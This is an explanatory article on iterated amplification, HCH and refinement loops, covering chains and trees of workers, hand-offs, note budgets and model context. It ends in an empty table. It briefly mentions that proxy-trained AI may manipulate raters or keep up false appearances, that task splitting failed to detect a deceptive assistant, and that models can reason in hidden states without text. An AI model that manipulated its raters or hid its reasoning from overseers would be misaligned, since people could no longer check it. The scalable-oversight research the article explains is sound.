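# Iterated amplification and the repeated refinement of answers in AI alignment

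## What iterated amplification and repeated refinement are

Iterated amplification is a proposed way of training AI systems on tasks that people can neither do nor judge without help. A person answers hard questions with help from several copies of an AI model. Developers then train a new model to give the same answers directly, and the person uses copies of the new model to answer harder questions. The researcher Paul Christiano set out the idea in online posts from 2016. Iterated amplification belongs to a wider family of procedures in which a person or a model improves an existing answer, often many times. Researchers now routinely use the simplest of these procedures for mathematical proofs and computer code.

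### A proof improved in rounds

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, applied such a procedure to the International Mathematical Olympiad, a school contest whose problems require full proofs. They gave a problem to Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could use at most 32,768 tokens for reasoning (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The model almost always reached this limit before it had solved the problem, and most of the resulting proofs were poor. Huang and Yang then asked the model to review and improve each draft, which gave it a second reasoning budget, and the drafts got noticeably better. Next, a separate call to the model checked the proof step by step and wrote a bug report listing critical errors and gaps in the justification, with instructions not to fix them. Another call revised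 the proof using the report, and the cycle of checking and revision continued. According to *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the published code allows at most 30 such iterations, accepts a proof once it has passed five checks and stops after ten failures in a row.

With this procedure, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad. When they instead wrote 32 proofs per problem and picked the best, they scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively. Huang and Yang allowed repeated runs of the whole procedure, so some of the gain may come from extra computation rather than refinement.

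Each pass over the proof is a *round*, in which one *worker* takes an earlier answer and does a bounded amount of work to return a new one. The worker here is a single call to a model with a fixed reasoning budget, but it could also be a person with ten minutes. A *chain* is a sequence of rounds, each building on the one before. The examiner is a *checker*, meaning any test, proof verifier, model or person that judges whether an answer is right.

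Checkers vary widely in reliability. Huang and Yang's is a language model. They observed that it seldom misses a critical error but sometimes objects to steps that no mathematician would question, though they did not measure how often either happens. *MathForm* (2026) describes a loop with a partly mechanical checker. A model translates mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. The Lean compiler rejects any translation with bad syntax or missing definitions, so the next round starts from a specific error message. Another model still has to judge whether the translation means the same as the original. Of the translations that pass both checks, about 69% do so in the first round, 20% in the second and 11% in the third and final round.

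The *hand-off* is whatever passes from one round to the next, and it matters because of how language models work. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines a model's context as the set of tokens the model has before it when it produces more text. The context window is the limit on their number. While the model processes those tokens, it computes large arrays of numbers, called internal activations, which hold what it has worked out so far. A new call starts without these activations and has only its input and what training has fixed in the network. Anthropic's engineers, whom VentureBeat quotes, wrote of long-running projects that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." Developers get round this by saving information outside the model. For instance, Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets its model Claude write files in one session and read them in another.

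The olympiad procedure thus depends on a *text hand-off*, in which the next worker must read a written proof and a bug report. The *catch-up cost* is the part of the round spent reading and understanding earlier work. In a *memory hand-off*, the next worker would instead receive the previous worker's internal state, meaning a model's activations or a person's memories. For people, this is only a thought experiment.

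### The problem that the rounds are meant to solve

To train a model, developers need a training signal, some indication of how good its behaviour is. A program can work out who won a game of Go, a person can label a photograph, and expert mathematicians can mark an olympiad proof. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, are more concerned with answers that no one can mark. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, pointed to tasks "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can demonstrate the right behaviour in these tasks. People might be able to judge the outcome after some years, but that is too slow for training.

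Developers in this position tend to use a proxy instead. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and usually accompanies real benefit. But a system that pursues it hard enough may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate the users who give the ratings.

Their alternative rests on two assumptions, which OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrates with the computer network. The first is that a person who cannot do the whole task can still break it into smaller parts, such as attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. The second is that a person can do the smallest parts, such as saying whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. If both hold, people can supply and check short pieces of work that can add up to an answer nobody could have supplied or checked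 as a whole.

In this kind of structure, called a *tree*, a worker splits a question into subquestions, gives them to other workers and combines their answers. In the olympiad case, a worker who could not prove the theorem might name three lemmas (smaller results) that together would be enough to prove it, send each to a different worker and combine their proofs.

Most of the doubt about iterated amplification concerns how tasks are split. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks covered what a conversation was about, but the split left out the question of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Even if each worker had done its part perfectly, the combined answer would not have addressed that question.

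Researchers now call the problem *scalable oversight*. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) defines this as the question of whether an overseer with limited means can evaluate and steer a more capable system while using far fewer resources. Amplification is one approach, and debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, is another. The basic hope has changed little since 2018. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes it as the hope that people can check the easier subtasks and that their judgements can then be carried up to the main task.

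### HCH, the ideal case

Christiano began his account of what such a tree might achieve by trying to define what a given person would consider the right answer to a question. In an early post, *Implementing our considered judgment*, he imagines someone who has a few days to answer a question Q. The person may reason, write programs, run experiments, talk to friends and consult an oracle. The oracle immediately answers any other question Q′ with the person's considered judgement about Q′, meaning the answer the person would give after the same few days with the same oracle.

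The definition is circular, and Christiano gave the circle a precise form. Let J be the function that the oracle computes, taking questions to answers. Let R[J] be the function that gives the person's final answers when the person can consult J. R[J] should be at least as good as J, since the person can always just repeat what J returns. J reflects the person's considered judgement if

J = R[J],

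that is, if further reflection leaves the answers as they were. An answer that a further round leaves unchanged is a *fixed point*. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem at least one such J exists, provided that J may give its answers partly at random.

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a more compact version of the same idea. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted in January 2016, Paul Christiano (2018) imagines a man called Hugh with a question-answering machine. The machine perfectly imitates how Hugh would answer each question if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano proposed HCH as the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though he acknowledged that it had many problems.

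No one can run HCH, because it needs an unlimited supply of perfect copies of one person. Time also has to stop for each copy while the copies below finish their work, as Rafael Harth pointed out in a comment on the post. Even a modest finite version would be too large to run. Another commenter, cousin_it, asked what ten levels of people could do if each person had one day and could put ten questions to the level below. Such a tree would use about 1.1 billion working days, or three million years. Christiano guessed that the people in it might get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if they could pass each other pointers to stored material, but added that most people were less optimistic.

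Christiano also questioned whether the ideal is a good one. A four-year-old's considered judgement about political economy would be no better than the child's first reaction, however many copies of the child took part. Christiano thought there was a good chance that an adult with a few days to think has passed some threshold that the child has not, because the adult knows to ask how to approach a question. This is still a conjecture, and much of the case for HCH depends on it. A second difficulty is that several sets of answers may satisfy the definition of HCH when questions can lead back to themselves. One such set might consist of what Christiano called a virus, an answer that causes whoever reads it to give that same answer to everything. A set of answers that repeated rounds drift into and then stay in is called an *attractor*, and the definition of HCH does not guarantee that the answers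 in it are good.

### From the ideal to a training loop

A real procedure has to approach HCH with finite means. *Amplification* makes a worker more capable by letting it use several copies of itself or a model, or several rounds. In Ought's *Factored Cognition*, for example, a person has fifteen minutes to answer a question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to equally able copies who answer instantly. In Christiano's *Capability amplification* (October 2016), the worker is a system that cannot answer whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. Someone asks it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams) and how much sugar (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble.

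In the simplest scheme in the same post, one copy writes a useful hint for another copy, which then answers. Huang and Yang's second call, which continues an unfinished draft, closely resembles this scheme.

*Distillation* is training a model to give directly the answers that the slower amplified system gives. Huang and Yang did not train any models, but developers could distil their procedure by training Gemini on the proofs that the examiner accepted, in the hope that it would learn to write proofs of that standard in a single call.

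Iterated amplification alternates between amplification and distillation. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for a human expert H who works with several copies of a model X. At the start X answers at random, so H in effect works alone, and X learns to copy H's simplest answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into parts that X can handle. X learns those answers in turn, and the cycle repeats, with the team always a little more capable than X alone. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* reduces the loop to one repeated line, A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A)), where A is the model. According to Chi Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), a cycle in which amplification adds ability *a* and distillation loses *d* is worth running only if *a* is larger than *d*. If all goes well,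 the final model approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of H would say, which is as close to HCH as training can bring it.

Cotra compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained without human games. In AlphaGo Zero, a search through possible moves amplifies a neural network's judgement, and the network then learns to predict the result of the search. Iterated amplification differs in that it has no outside measure of success like the rules of Go, which determine who has won. Its standard for a good answer comes only from how the person chooses to split questions and combine the replies.

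Refining an answer, splitting a question and training on the results are separate choices, although people often conflate them. Huang and Yang refine whole proofs without dividing the problem or changing the model. HCH splits questions but involves no training. Christiano and colleagues split questions to produce training data. The trained model then answers directly, without splitting the question, and may solve the problem differently from the person who divided it. They regard this as an advantage, because working on the parts of a problem independently can be much less efficient than working on the whole.

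Refining and splitting are harder to tell apart. The hint scheme is a chain of two rounds, but Christiano also described it as a special case of a tree, in which the leader asks a single copy a single question. In practice, the two methods differ in how much each worker has to understand. In a chain like the olympiad one, every worker must understand the whole answer within one round, whereas workers in a tree can each see a small part, provided the question can be divided without losing its purpose. Training also requires the new model to keep the aims of the system it imitates as well as its skill.

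### A short history

Christiano posted *Humans Consulting HCH* in January 2016 and *Capability amplification* that October. Ought, a non-profit, presented its factored cognition project in May 2018. One of its experiments had programmers work in relay. The paper by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei followed in October 2018, and Christiano's posts began reappearing as a sequence on the forum LessWrong in late 2018. Ought published its report on evaluating arguments step by step in January 2020 and a tutorial on programs built from many language-model calls in September 2022.

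Refinement by language models has a partly separate history. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) traces much of it, from Self-Refine (Madaan and colleagues, 2023), through Huang and Yang's pipeline and DeepSeekMath-V2 (both 2025), to Aletheia (2026), an agent for research-level mathematics with separate generator, verifier and reviser. In December 2025, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning, named that year the "Year of the Refinement Loop" (ARC Prize, 2025), and *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) called the loop's emergence the year's defining theme.

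## How to build one round on the last

A worker who runs out of time can leave the unfinished answer to someone else. The basic unit in Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* is a person, H, who has 15 minutes for a task. Working alone, H can solve only what fits into 15 minutes. The next simplest arrangement calls H several times in a row, and for three calls it looks like this:

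f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

Here x is the task and f(x, 3) is the answer after three calls. H takes the task, the number of calls still to come, and the partial answer from the previous call. The calls run from the inside out, starting with H(x, 2, "init"). The first worker sees the task, learns that two more workers will follow, and gets the placeholder "init" in place of an earlier answer. The result goes to the second worker, who has one successor, and the second worker's result goes to the third. The third worker receives a 0, which means that nobody will follow, and so has to return a finished answer.

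With n rounds in place of three, the procedure starts from y(0) = "init" and computes

y(k) = H(x, n − k, y(k − 1))

for k = 1, 2, and so on up to n. The final answer is y(n). Twenty rounds give five hours of work, although no one has worked for more than 15 minutes. Workers can sketch, revise and leave notes for their successors, as long as they can write and read the notes in the time they have.

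Every worker receives the original task x along with the previous answer. A worker who saw only the draft would have to guess the question, and small misreadings could build up from round to round. The countdown of remaining rounds is also useful, because a worker with ten successors can try an idea that may fail, while the last worker should tidy up the existing answer.

### Putting the countdown into the question

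Ought's formula needs a program that calls the workers in order and keeps count. The workers in HCH don't need one if the question includes the number of iterations. Suppose a hospital manager asks, "What are the best ideas for shortening emergency department waits that I can come up with in N iterations?" A worker who receives this question with N = 1 spends the whole round thinking and writes down the result. A worker who receives it with a larger N first asks a copy the same question with N − 1, then studies the reply and spends the rest of the round improving it.

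With N = 3, worker A first asks B for the best ideas from two iterations, and B asks C for the best ideas from one. C, who has nobody to ask, thinks for 15 minutes and suggests more nurses at night, a separate queue for minor injuries and faster blood tests. B reads this list, looks at the hospital's records and notices that most of the waiting is for a ward bed after treatment. B therefore puts earlier discharge from the wards at the top of the list and drops the extra nurses. A reads B's version, sees that earlier discharge will fail unless the pharmacy prepares medicines the evening before, adds that step and replies to the manager.

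The requests pass from A to C and the work passes back from C to A, so this is the same chain as Ought's, with C as the innermost call. But Ought's number counts the rounds still to come, whereas N counts the rounds so far, including the worker's own. C sees only N = 1 and cannot tell whether the answer will go straight to the manager or to a long line of further workers. C may therefore polish a short list when it would be better to explore. Designers can avoid this by passing both numbers. Vaniver, a commenter on Christiano's post about HCH, similarly suggested that in trees, Hugh could pass along a measure of how finely the workers have already divided a question, or the full series of questions that led to it.

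The falling number also guarantees that the process ends. Another commenter on the post, Richard_Kennaway, asked how HCH could answer anything, since if Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, the simulated Hugh will do the same. Vaniver agreed that passing a question on unchanged leads to an infinite tower in which no one does any work. Each request has to be smaller than the one before in some definite sense. In a tree, the subquestions are narrower than the question, while in the hospital example the question stays just as broad and only N shrinks. HCH can therefore help with a question nobody knows how to split, as long as each worker can take in the whole answer so far and still have time to improve it.

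Richard_Kennaway still doubted the gain. He saw no clear benefit unless the machine simulates Hugh faster than Hugh thinks, and even then Hugh only gets the answer he would have reached unaided, but sooner. This is roughly what a chain does and what it is for. A million rounds of 15 minutes come to more than 28 years of continuous thinking. No one will spend that long on one question, but a fast enough model might complete as many rounds in much less time.

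### Calls and elapsed time in chains and trees

Ought's second basic arrangement is a tree with a limit of n calls in total. To multiply 351 by 5019, the worker at the top can ask for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, then add the three replies to get 1,761,669. As n goes to infinity, this arrangement becomes HCH.

Suppose that each worker asks three subquestions and that there are four levels below the top. The tree then needs

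1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121

calls. All the workers on one level can work at the same time, so the elapsed time depends on the number of levels and comes to about five rounds. A chain of 121 rounds uses just as much labour but takes 121 rounds, because no worker can start before the previous one has finished. In general, a tree with b subquestions per worker and d levels below the top takes 1 + b + b² + … + b^d calls and about d + 1 rounds of elapsed time.

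The figure of five rounds holds only if a worker can both split the question and combine the replies within a single round. A real worker, unlike one in HCH, also has to wait for replies. If the clock keeps running during the wait, the whole tree has to finish within the top worker's 15 minutes, which defeats the purpose. Ought considers three solutions. The first is to stop the clock, but this gives a human worker extra time to think, so the work no longer comes in short pieces. The second is for the worker to write a simple program in advance to combine the replies, but then nobody can react to an unexpected one. The third, which Ought prefers, is to bring in a new worker after each reply, who carries on from the written record. The first worker's unwritten thoughts are lost, but Ought considers this probably acceptable if workers can add notes.

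This third option puts a short chain inside every branching point of the tree. If one worker splits each question and another combines the three replies, the 40 workers above the bottom level become 80, and the total rises from 121 calls to 161. The longest path has four rounds of splitting, one round at the bottom and four rounds of combining.

| Arrangement | Calls | Elapsed rounds | Elapsed time at 15 minutes a round |
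|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 121 | 121 | 30 hours 15 minutes |
| Tree, same worker splits and combines | 121 | 5 | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Tree, separate workers split and combine | 161 | 9 | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Tree with only one worker available at a time | 121 | 121 | 30 hours 15 minutes |

The tree is fast, but few of its workers can build on what others have found. In the 121-call tree, 81 workers are at the bottom and get no help from anyone, and workers on different branches do not see each other's results. If the hospital manager's question went to a tree, the top worker might divide it into arrival, treatment and discharge, and give each part a third of the effort. The worker on discharge might discover that nearly all the delay is there, but by then the other two branches would have used their share. In the chain, B made that discovery and A could act on it straight away.

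Separate branches can also repeat each other's work. Vaniver pointed out that a tree used to find a mathematical proof could prove the same lemma thousands of times. Ought's remedy is a cache, a table of earlier questions and replies that the system checks before it calls a worker. Delaying subquestions until someone needs the replies may also save work, but the delays use up some of the time the tree was meant to save.

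### Pointers and budgets

In both basic arrangements, a worker has to receive everything in one message. Nobody could sort a list of a million items this way, because the first worker could not read the list in 15 minutes. To get around this, Ought uses pointers, which are short labels that stand for data without displaying it. A worker who sees the question "What is #1 times #2?" can open either label to see the number, or pass both on unopened. Similarly, a worker can receive a book as its first few sentences and a pointer to the rest.

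Pointers keep each worker's reading short however large the material is, and they make caching more effective. If a worker decides what to do without opening #1, the system can reuse that decision whatever #1 contains. However, workers must choose what to open based on very little information, and a worker who does not open the relevant passage of the book may never find out that it was relevant.

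Ought recommends that workers should not be able to change the data behind a pointer. Each worker can then follow a simple instruction to return whatever will be most useful to the one who asked. If a worker could alter data that distant parts of the tree were using, good behaviour would be much harder to define. Live resources, such as a conversation with a user or a computer that keeps its state, need different treatment because several workers acting on them at once would interfere with each other. Ought suggests using a pointer that nobody can copy for these resources. A worker who passes the pointer on loses access, and each pointer can be used for only one message, with a new pointer included in the reply.

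Budgets limit how many calls each branch may use. A worker who asks a subquestion states how many of the remaining calls the reply may use, and the system deducts the number the branch actually uses. In the tree above, the top worker uses one call and can allow 40 for each of the three subquestions. If the first reply takes only 12, the worker has 28 left for a follow-up or a harder part of the problem. The top worker can reassign those calls only by holding some questions back until the first reply arrives, so adjusting budgets this way is slower than asking all the questions at once.

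Ought also wants budgets for a theoretical reason. HCH has no limit on calls, so its definition does not determine what a limited system should do. Ought hopes for a guarantee that, for any task and any achievable quality, some finite amount of computation is enough. To state or test such a guarantee, a designer must first define what the procedure does with each finite budget.

### Follow-up questions and the two versions of HCH

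In the basic tree, a worker gets one question and gives one reply. This is often wasteful. Someone who has just worked out how patients move through a hospital can probably answer a second question about it with little extra work, while a new worker would have to start again.

People use the name HCH for both the basic tree and a version with more communication. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, distinguishes the two as *weak HCH* and *strong HCH*. In weak HCH, workers can only ask, split and answer questions. In strong HCH, they can also communicate directly with each other, and read and write in a shared external memory. Most people mean the weak version by "HCH", whereas Christiano came to mean the strong one.

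The FAQ illustrates the difference with a person who has to design a rocket without knowing calculus. In weak HCH, the person's copies can pass on what they learn only through replies up the tree, and a copy on another branch may have to learn it again. In strong HCH, the knowledge can build up in the shared memory, with each copy doing a small job that makes sense only as part of the whole. Its author admitted to being somewhat confused about how this would work in detail.

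Ought describes a way to send follow-up questions. A worker creates a pointer, @1, to another worker who has not yet received any messages. Sending a question to @1 returns a reply and a second pointer, @2, to the same worker after that exchange. The questioner can continue from @2, or go back to @1 and ask something else as though the first exchange had never happened. Workers can also send questions back to whoever asked them a question. For example, a worker who has to find a distance can ask which unit would be most useful.

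No one can return a person to an earlier state of mind, so with human workers "@2" has to refer to a written record that a different person reads before replying. Language models fit the scheme better because a developer can save a transcript and continue it in several ways.

### Shared workspaces that later workers can change

So far, workers have only added to the record. They could also edit a shared workspace, for instance by overwriting one field in a form or rewriting a paragraph. Ought lists several possible formats for this workspace, including plain text, outlines, computational notebooks and the saved state of a whole virtual computer. In every case, Ought would set a fixed limit on how much a worker sees at once.

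Editing keeps the workspace from growing with every round and makes each worker's job smaller, because they only have to find one helpful change. But later workers see only the current version. If B deletes the proposal for more nurses without saying why, a worker ten rounds later may well put it back. Ought's response is to stop treating a series of workers as an imitation of one person with a continuous memory. Each worker has 15 minutes to make one change to the workspace, and then passes on only the workspace itself.

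In an ordinary tree, however, a reply is final, and Ought worried about how much this demands of each worker. If the worker at the top makes a bad mistake, the whole answer is wrong, and a mistake further down can spread upwards if nobody catches it. Adding workers makes it more likely that someone will make a mistake. If each of 121 workers had an independent 1% chance of making a serious error, the chance of at least one such error would be about 70%.

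Ought therefore proposes to keep every workspace open after it has produced a reply. Each workspace begins with an empty answer, and a worker who later receives it makes a small improvement, or passes if none comes to mind. The system marks a workspace as stale, meaning that someone needs to look at it again, when a reply it used changes or when a worker rewords the subquestion it answers. Every workspace in the tree thus becomes a chain of improvements that can start again at any time. In the hospital case, the discovery about beds would reach the top workspace, and a worker there could reword the other two subquestions or add money to the third.

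Persistent workspaces seem the most forgiving of these designs, but Ought left much of the design open. Each worker sees only one workspace, so an algorithm has to choose which one comes next. Going through them all in turn might eventually produce good answers, but could waste a lot of labour. Ought's best guess was to give each branch a small budget at first and let the workspace above increase it later. A later worker can repair an error but can also introduce one into a correct answer, and Ought asked, without answering, whether the link between repeated improvement and reliability could be made precise.

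Each worker may act sensibly on what they can see while the tree as a whole goes wrong, so some errors are not visible from any single workspace. To find such errors, Ought suggests a command that turns the entire tree into data, which other workers can then explore through pointers. Ought recognised that this may be circular. The workers inspecting the tree also see only small parts of it, so they need to be good at combining local work in order to detect failures to combine it well.

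### What a limit on notes does to a chain

Because every hand-off has a maximum size, a chain must eventually loop if each worker sees only the task and the hand-off and is deterministic, meaning that the same input always leads to the same output. Suppose the hand-off, including the answer so far, is a string of B bits, so there are 2^B possible hand-offs. After 2^B rounds the chain has gone through 2^B + 1 hand-offs, counting the one it started with, so at least two must be identical. Once a hand-off repeats, each worker receives the same input as an earlier worker and returns the same output. The chain then stays in a loop forever, and a loop of length one is called a fixed point.

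If each round passes two bits to the next, for example, the only possible hand-offs are 00, 01, 10 and 11. A chain might go from 00 to 10 to 11 to 01, but the next round would then have to repeat one of the four.

For realistic notes, this bound is enormous. A page of 3,000 characters at eight bits each holds 24,000 bits, so the number of possible pages has more than 7,000 digits. No chain will run long enough for the bound alone to force a repetition, although a chain can start repeating itself much earlier, for example because a worker sees nothing to improve. The page's capacity limits the chain long before the bound does. Each worker receives only one page, however many rounds came before, and once that page is full, a worker who wants to add something has to remove or compress something else.

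Telling the worker how many rounds are left removes the forced repetition. The input is now the notes plus the countdown, and because the countdown falls each round, no input occurs twice. Suppose a chain of 1,000 rounds has to find a divisor of some large number, and the notes contain only the divisor or "none found". Without the countdown, a deterministic worker who reads "none found" will test the same candidate as the last worker did. With it, a worker with r rounds left can test r + 2, so the chain tries every number from 1,001 down to 2.

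The countdown is in effect a small extra memory that the controlling program maintains, and it needs about 20 bits to count a million rounds. It gives workers no extra room to record their findings, and a worker can still ignore it and repeat the last round's work. The number in the recursive question has the same effect as Ought's countdown. Random variation between workers also breaks the argument, because two workers with identical notes may do different things.

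Pointers are another way around the limit. Each worker still sees only a small amount, but the store behind the pointers can grow, and B has to count everything that a later worker could open. Ought observes that a chain or a tree with pointers can carry out any computation. Each worker could perform one step of a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time and can run any program. The worker would need to see only the current cell and pointers to its neighbours. This holds only in principle, with unlimited calls and storage, and a person who follows such steps need not understand the problem.

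### Choosing a chain, a tree or a mixture

A chain is the better starting point when a worker can read the whole current answer and still have most of the round left to work on it, and may need to change any part in light of another. Examples include proofs of moderate length, short programs and plans like the hospital's. A chain also suits a problem whose main difficulty nobody has located yet, because each worker can redirect the effort.

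A tree is better when someone can list the subquestions in advance and perfect answers to all of them would settle the original question. Searching a year of server logs for a known type of attack meets this condition, because workers can search each day's log separately. The subtasks in the 2026 experiment on detecting deception did not meet it. Needing a quick answer, or having more material than one worker can read, is a reason to look for a split that meets the condition, but it doesn't make other splits safe.

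Many larger tasks can be divided only in part and call for a mixture of tree and chain. One worker can split the task into three parts, three chains of ten rounds can work on them at the same time, and a final chain of ten can refine the combined answer. This takes 41 calls and 21 rounds of elapsed time, and the last ten workers can fix gaps between the parts. If the right split is unclear, a few rounds of a chain should come first to find it. Persistent workspaces justify the added complexity when the parts depend on each other and are likely to change. When a single draft is too unreliable, several workers can write drafts in parallel for the next round to merge. This rule rests on the arithmetic and on Ought's reasoning, so designers should compare a chain and a tree with the same number of calls on a sample of their own tasks before choosing one.

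## What to pass on: written notes or memory

Chains and trees both depend on what each worker leaves for the next. The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner considers this a weak point of HCH. Steiner was responding to the argument that a reliable imitation of a group of researchers should find any solution the researchers could find, and would drift into bad answers only if they would too. Steiner agreed that a person's own thinking can drift over time, but argued that the copies in HCH pass messages through "tiny bottlenecks" compared with what a person can pass to their future self. In Steiner's version, each copy has to return an answer after thinking for about two weeks, whereas a person can carry their state of mind into the next day without having to turn it into an answer.

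The reply to Steiner accepted most of this but gave it less weight. An answer can be whatever the workers agree to treat as one, including a set of research notes, so a long project can continue over many rounds. Two weeks may be too short to learn everything earlier workers found, but rounds can be longer. Learning a result from text takes more effort than remembering how one developed it, and the reader misses intuitions the writer could not put into words, but according to the reply the chain loses "only that much overhead".

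If workers have time to rebuild a lost intuition, losing it merely slows the work. Suppose a mathematician has come to feel, after several failed attempts, that a family of methods will not work. The notes list the failures but can't convey the feeling. A reader might recover it by spending an hour on the failed attempts, which hardly matters in a two-week round. In a ten-minute round, no worker has that hour, so later workers may keep trying the same family of methods.

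### What a round costs

The time in a round goes to reading, useful work and writing, so

useful time = round length − reading − writing.

The share of a round left for useful work can vary widely, as two invented examples show. If a ten-minute round includes four minutes of reading and one of writing, five minutes are left, or 50% of the round. If a ten-day round includes one day of reading and half a day of writing, 8.5 days are left, or 85%. Ten of these long rounds give 85 days of useful work for 100 days of labour. The same amount of useful work would take 170 days at the short round's rate.

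Longer rounds help only if the notes grow more slowly than the rounds do. Reading takes up 40% of the short round but 10% of the long one. If ten days of work produced notes that took four days to read and one to write, only half of the long round would be useful, as in the short one.

The notes can also grow from round to round. Suppose every worker in a chain of ten-minute rounds spends a minute adding to the notes, each addition takes later workers a minute to read, and nobody removes anything. The first worker has nine useful minutes, the second has eight, and the tenth has none, so the chain makes no further progress. The table compares this with a chain in which every worker after the first reads for exactly four minutes.

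| Rounds | Total useful minutes, reading fixed at four minutes | Total useful minutes, reading grows by a minute a round |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29 | 35 |
| 10 | 54 | 45 |
| 20 | 104 | 45 |
| 100 | 504 | 45 |

The growing notes do better at first, because the early workers have little to read, but after ten rounds no more useful work gets done. Twenty-minute rounds with the same growth would yield 190 useful minutes before stalling, more than four times as many, because each round is longer and the chain lasts more rounds.

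Capping the notes prevents this, but a chain can also stall when a step takes longer than the useful part of a round and nobody can hand it over half finished. If a step requires holding a whole argument in mind for six minutes, workers with five useful minutes each will never complete it, no matter how many try. Learning can be such a step. Christiano guessed that a tree of people with a day each could get from no calculus to general relativity, and one objection was that a day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus. A worker who isn't fluent can't use notes that rely on calculus, however well written.

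Better writing can reduce the time workers spend reading notes. Spending an extra minute on a clear explanation saves time overall if it saves each of the next ten workers more than six seconds. Workers therefore have more reason to write carefully in the parts of the notes that will last, such as definitions and established results, and can write quickly in the parts that the next worker will replace.

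### Many short thinkers and one long thinker

The case for HCH often compares it to a person who has a very long time to think. John Wentworth challenged this comparison in a discussion of Ajeya Cotra's proposal to train models on tasks where they already know more than the people supervising them. Wentworth described a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve but not the law, and a lawyer who knows the law but not what the owner wants. Wentworth expected that an owner who was also a legal expert would draft a much better contract than the two could together, even if both tried to communicate.

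Rohin Shah suggested that an owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do as well as the expert. This is impractical, but Shah described it as one of the hopes behind iterated amplification. Wentworth objected that amplification adds people without giving any one of them more time, and saw no reason to expect the same benefits. Shah agreed that the structure is different, but said the safety argument needs only the weaker claim that a large team of copies of a non-expert could be as capable as an expert. Shah said the example of one person thinking for a long time is mostly an intuition for why that might be true.

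Cotra gave an example where the comparison works well. Someone choosing where to buy a house might consider hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods and dozens of relevant features. One person with enough time could examine them all. Many clones could each check one feature of one neighbourhood, while others combine the results and compare neighbourhoods in pairs until one is left. Wentworth observed that this assumes the problem can be split into parts. Cotra agreed, and said that the larger scheme depends in particular on being able to split up the question of how good an AI's proposed action is.

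Christiano hoped that HCH could be thought of as a person thinking for a long time, but nobody knows whether things will go well enough for that. Christiano added that it is unclear what 10,000 years of human thought would mean, and that HCH is one way to give the phrase a definite meaning.

Differences in how much has to be passed on explain much of the disagreement. A clone who checks the crime rate in one neighbourhood can report almost everything useful in a number, but someone who has studied contract law for a year has a sense of which clauses will cause trouble that they cannot report so briefly. Wentworth's example fits HCH imperfectly, since the lawyer and the owner start with different knowledge, while copies of one person share a background and a way of writing. But copies also come to know different things once they have worked on different questions.

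A chain of workers is closer than a tree to one person thinking for a long time, because each worker in a chain can reconsider the whole answer. If the workers were copies of one person and could pass on their memories completely, the chain would be that person thinking for a long time. If they can pass on only text, how close the chain comes depends on how much of the relevant understanding each worker can rebuild from the text within a round.

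### What one model call can leave for the next

Steiner's objection is weaker for language models than for people. People remember far more than they write down, whereas in a standard language model the text in the context determines the activations. If a second call to the same model reads the complete transcript of the first, including all its written reasoning, it computes the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. Passing work on as text therefore doesn't in itself lose information for such a model, but shortening the transcript does.

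Passing on the full transcript takes more compute each round and soon fills the context window. Suppose a model has a window of 200,000 tokens and each round adds 20,000. In the tenth round, the model reads 180,000 tokens of earlier work and fills the rest of the window, leaving no room for an eleventh. Over the ten rounds, it reads 900,000 tokens of earlier work. If each round instead replaced the previous summary with a new one of 2,000 tokens, the model would read 18,000 tokens of earlier work over ten rounds and could continue. The refinement method Parallel-Distill-Refine relies on a bounded workspace of this kind.

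A model can read faster than a person because it can process many tokens of existing text at once, although it has to produce new text one token at a time. The length of a transcript is therefore limited more by the context window than by reading time.

Developers can reduce the reading further by saving activations. As the model reads, it stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for each token at each layer, and uses them to look up that token later. A call that continues exactly the same text can load this stored *cache* instead of rereading the text. The cache is much larger than the text. A model with 64 layers that stores a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each at every layer, with two bytes per number, needs about 262,000 bytes per token, while a token is about four characters of text. For 10,000 tokens, the cache takes up about 2.6 gigabytes and the text about 40 kilobytes.

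A more radical option is to let the model work without producing words. Normally, a model ends each step by choosing one token, and the next step starts from that choice. A developer can instead feed the step's internal result, called the *hidden state*, back in as the next input. A choice among 150,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state of 5,120 16-bit numbers can hold about 82,000 bits, though the model probably uses only a small part of that capacity. The text then no longer determines the activations, because some of the work was never written as text.

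| Hand-off | What it keeps | What it loses | Tokens and time | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
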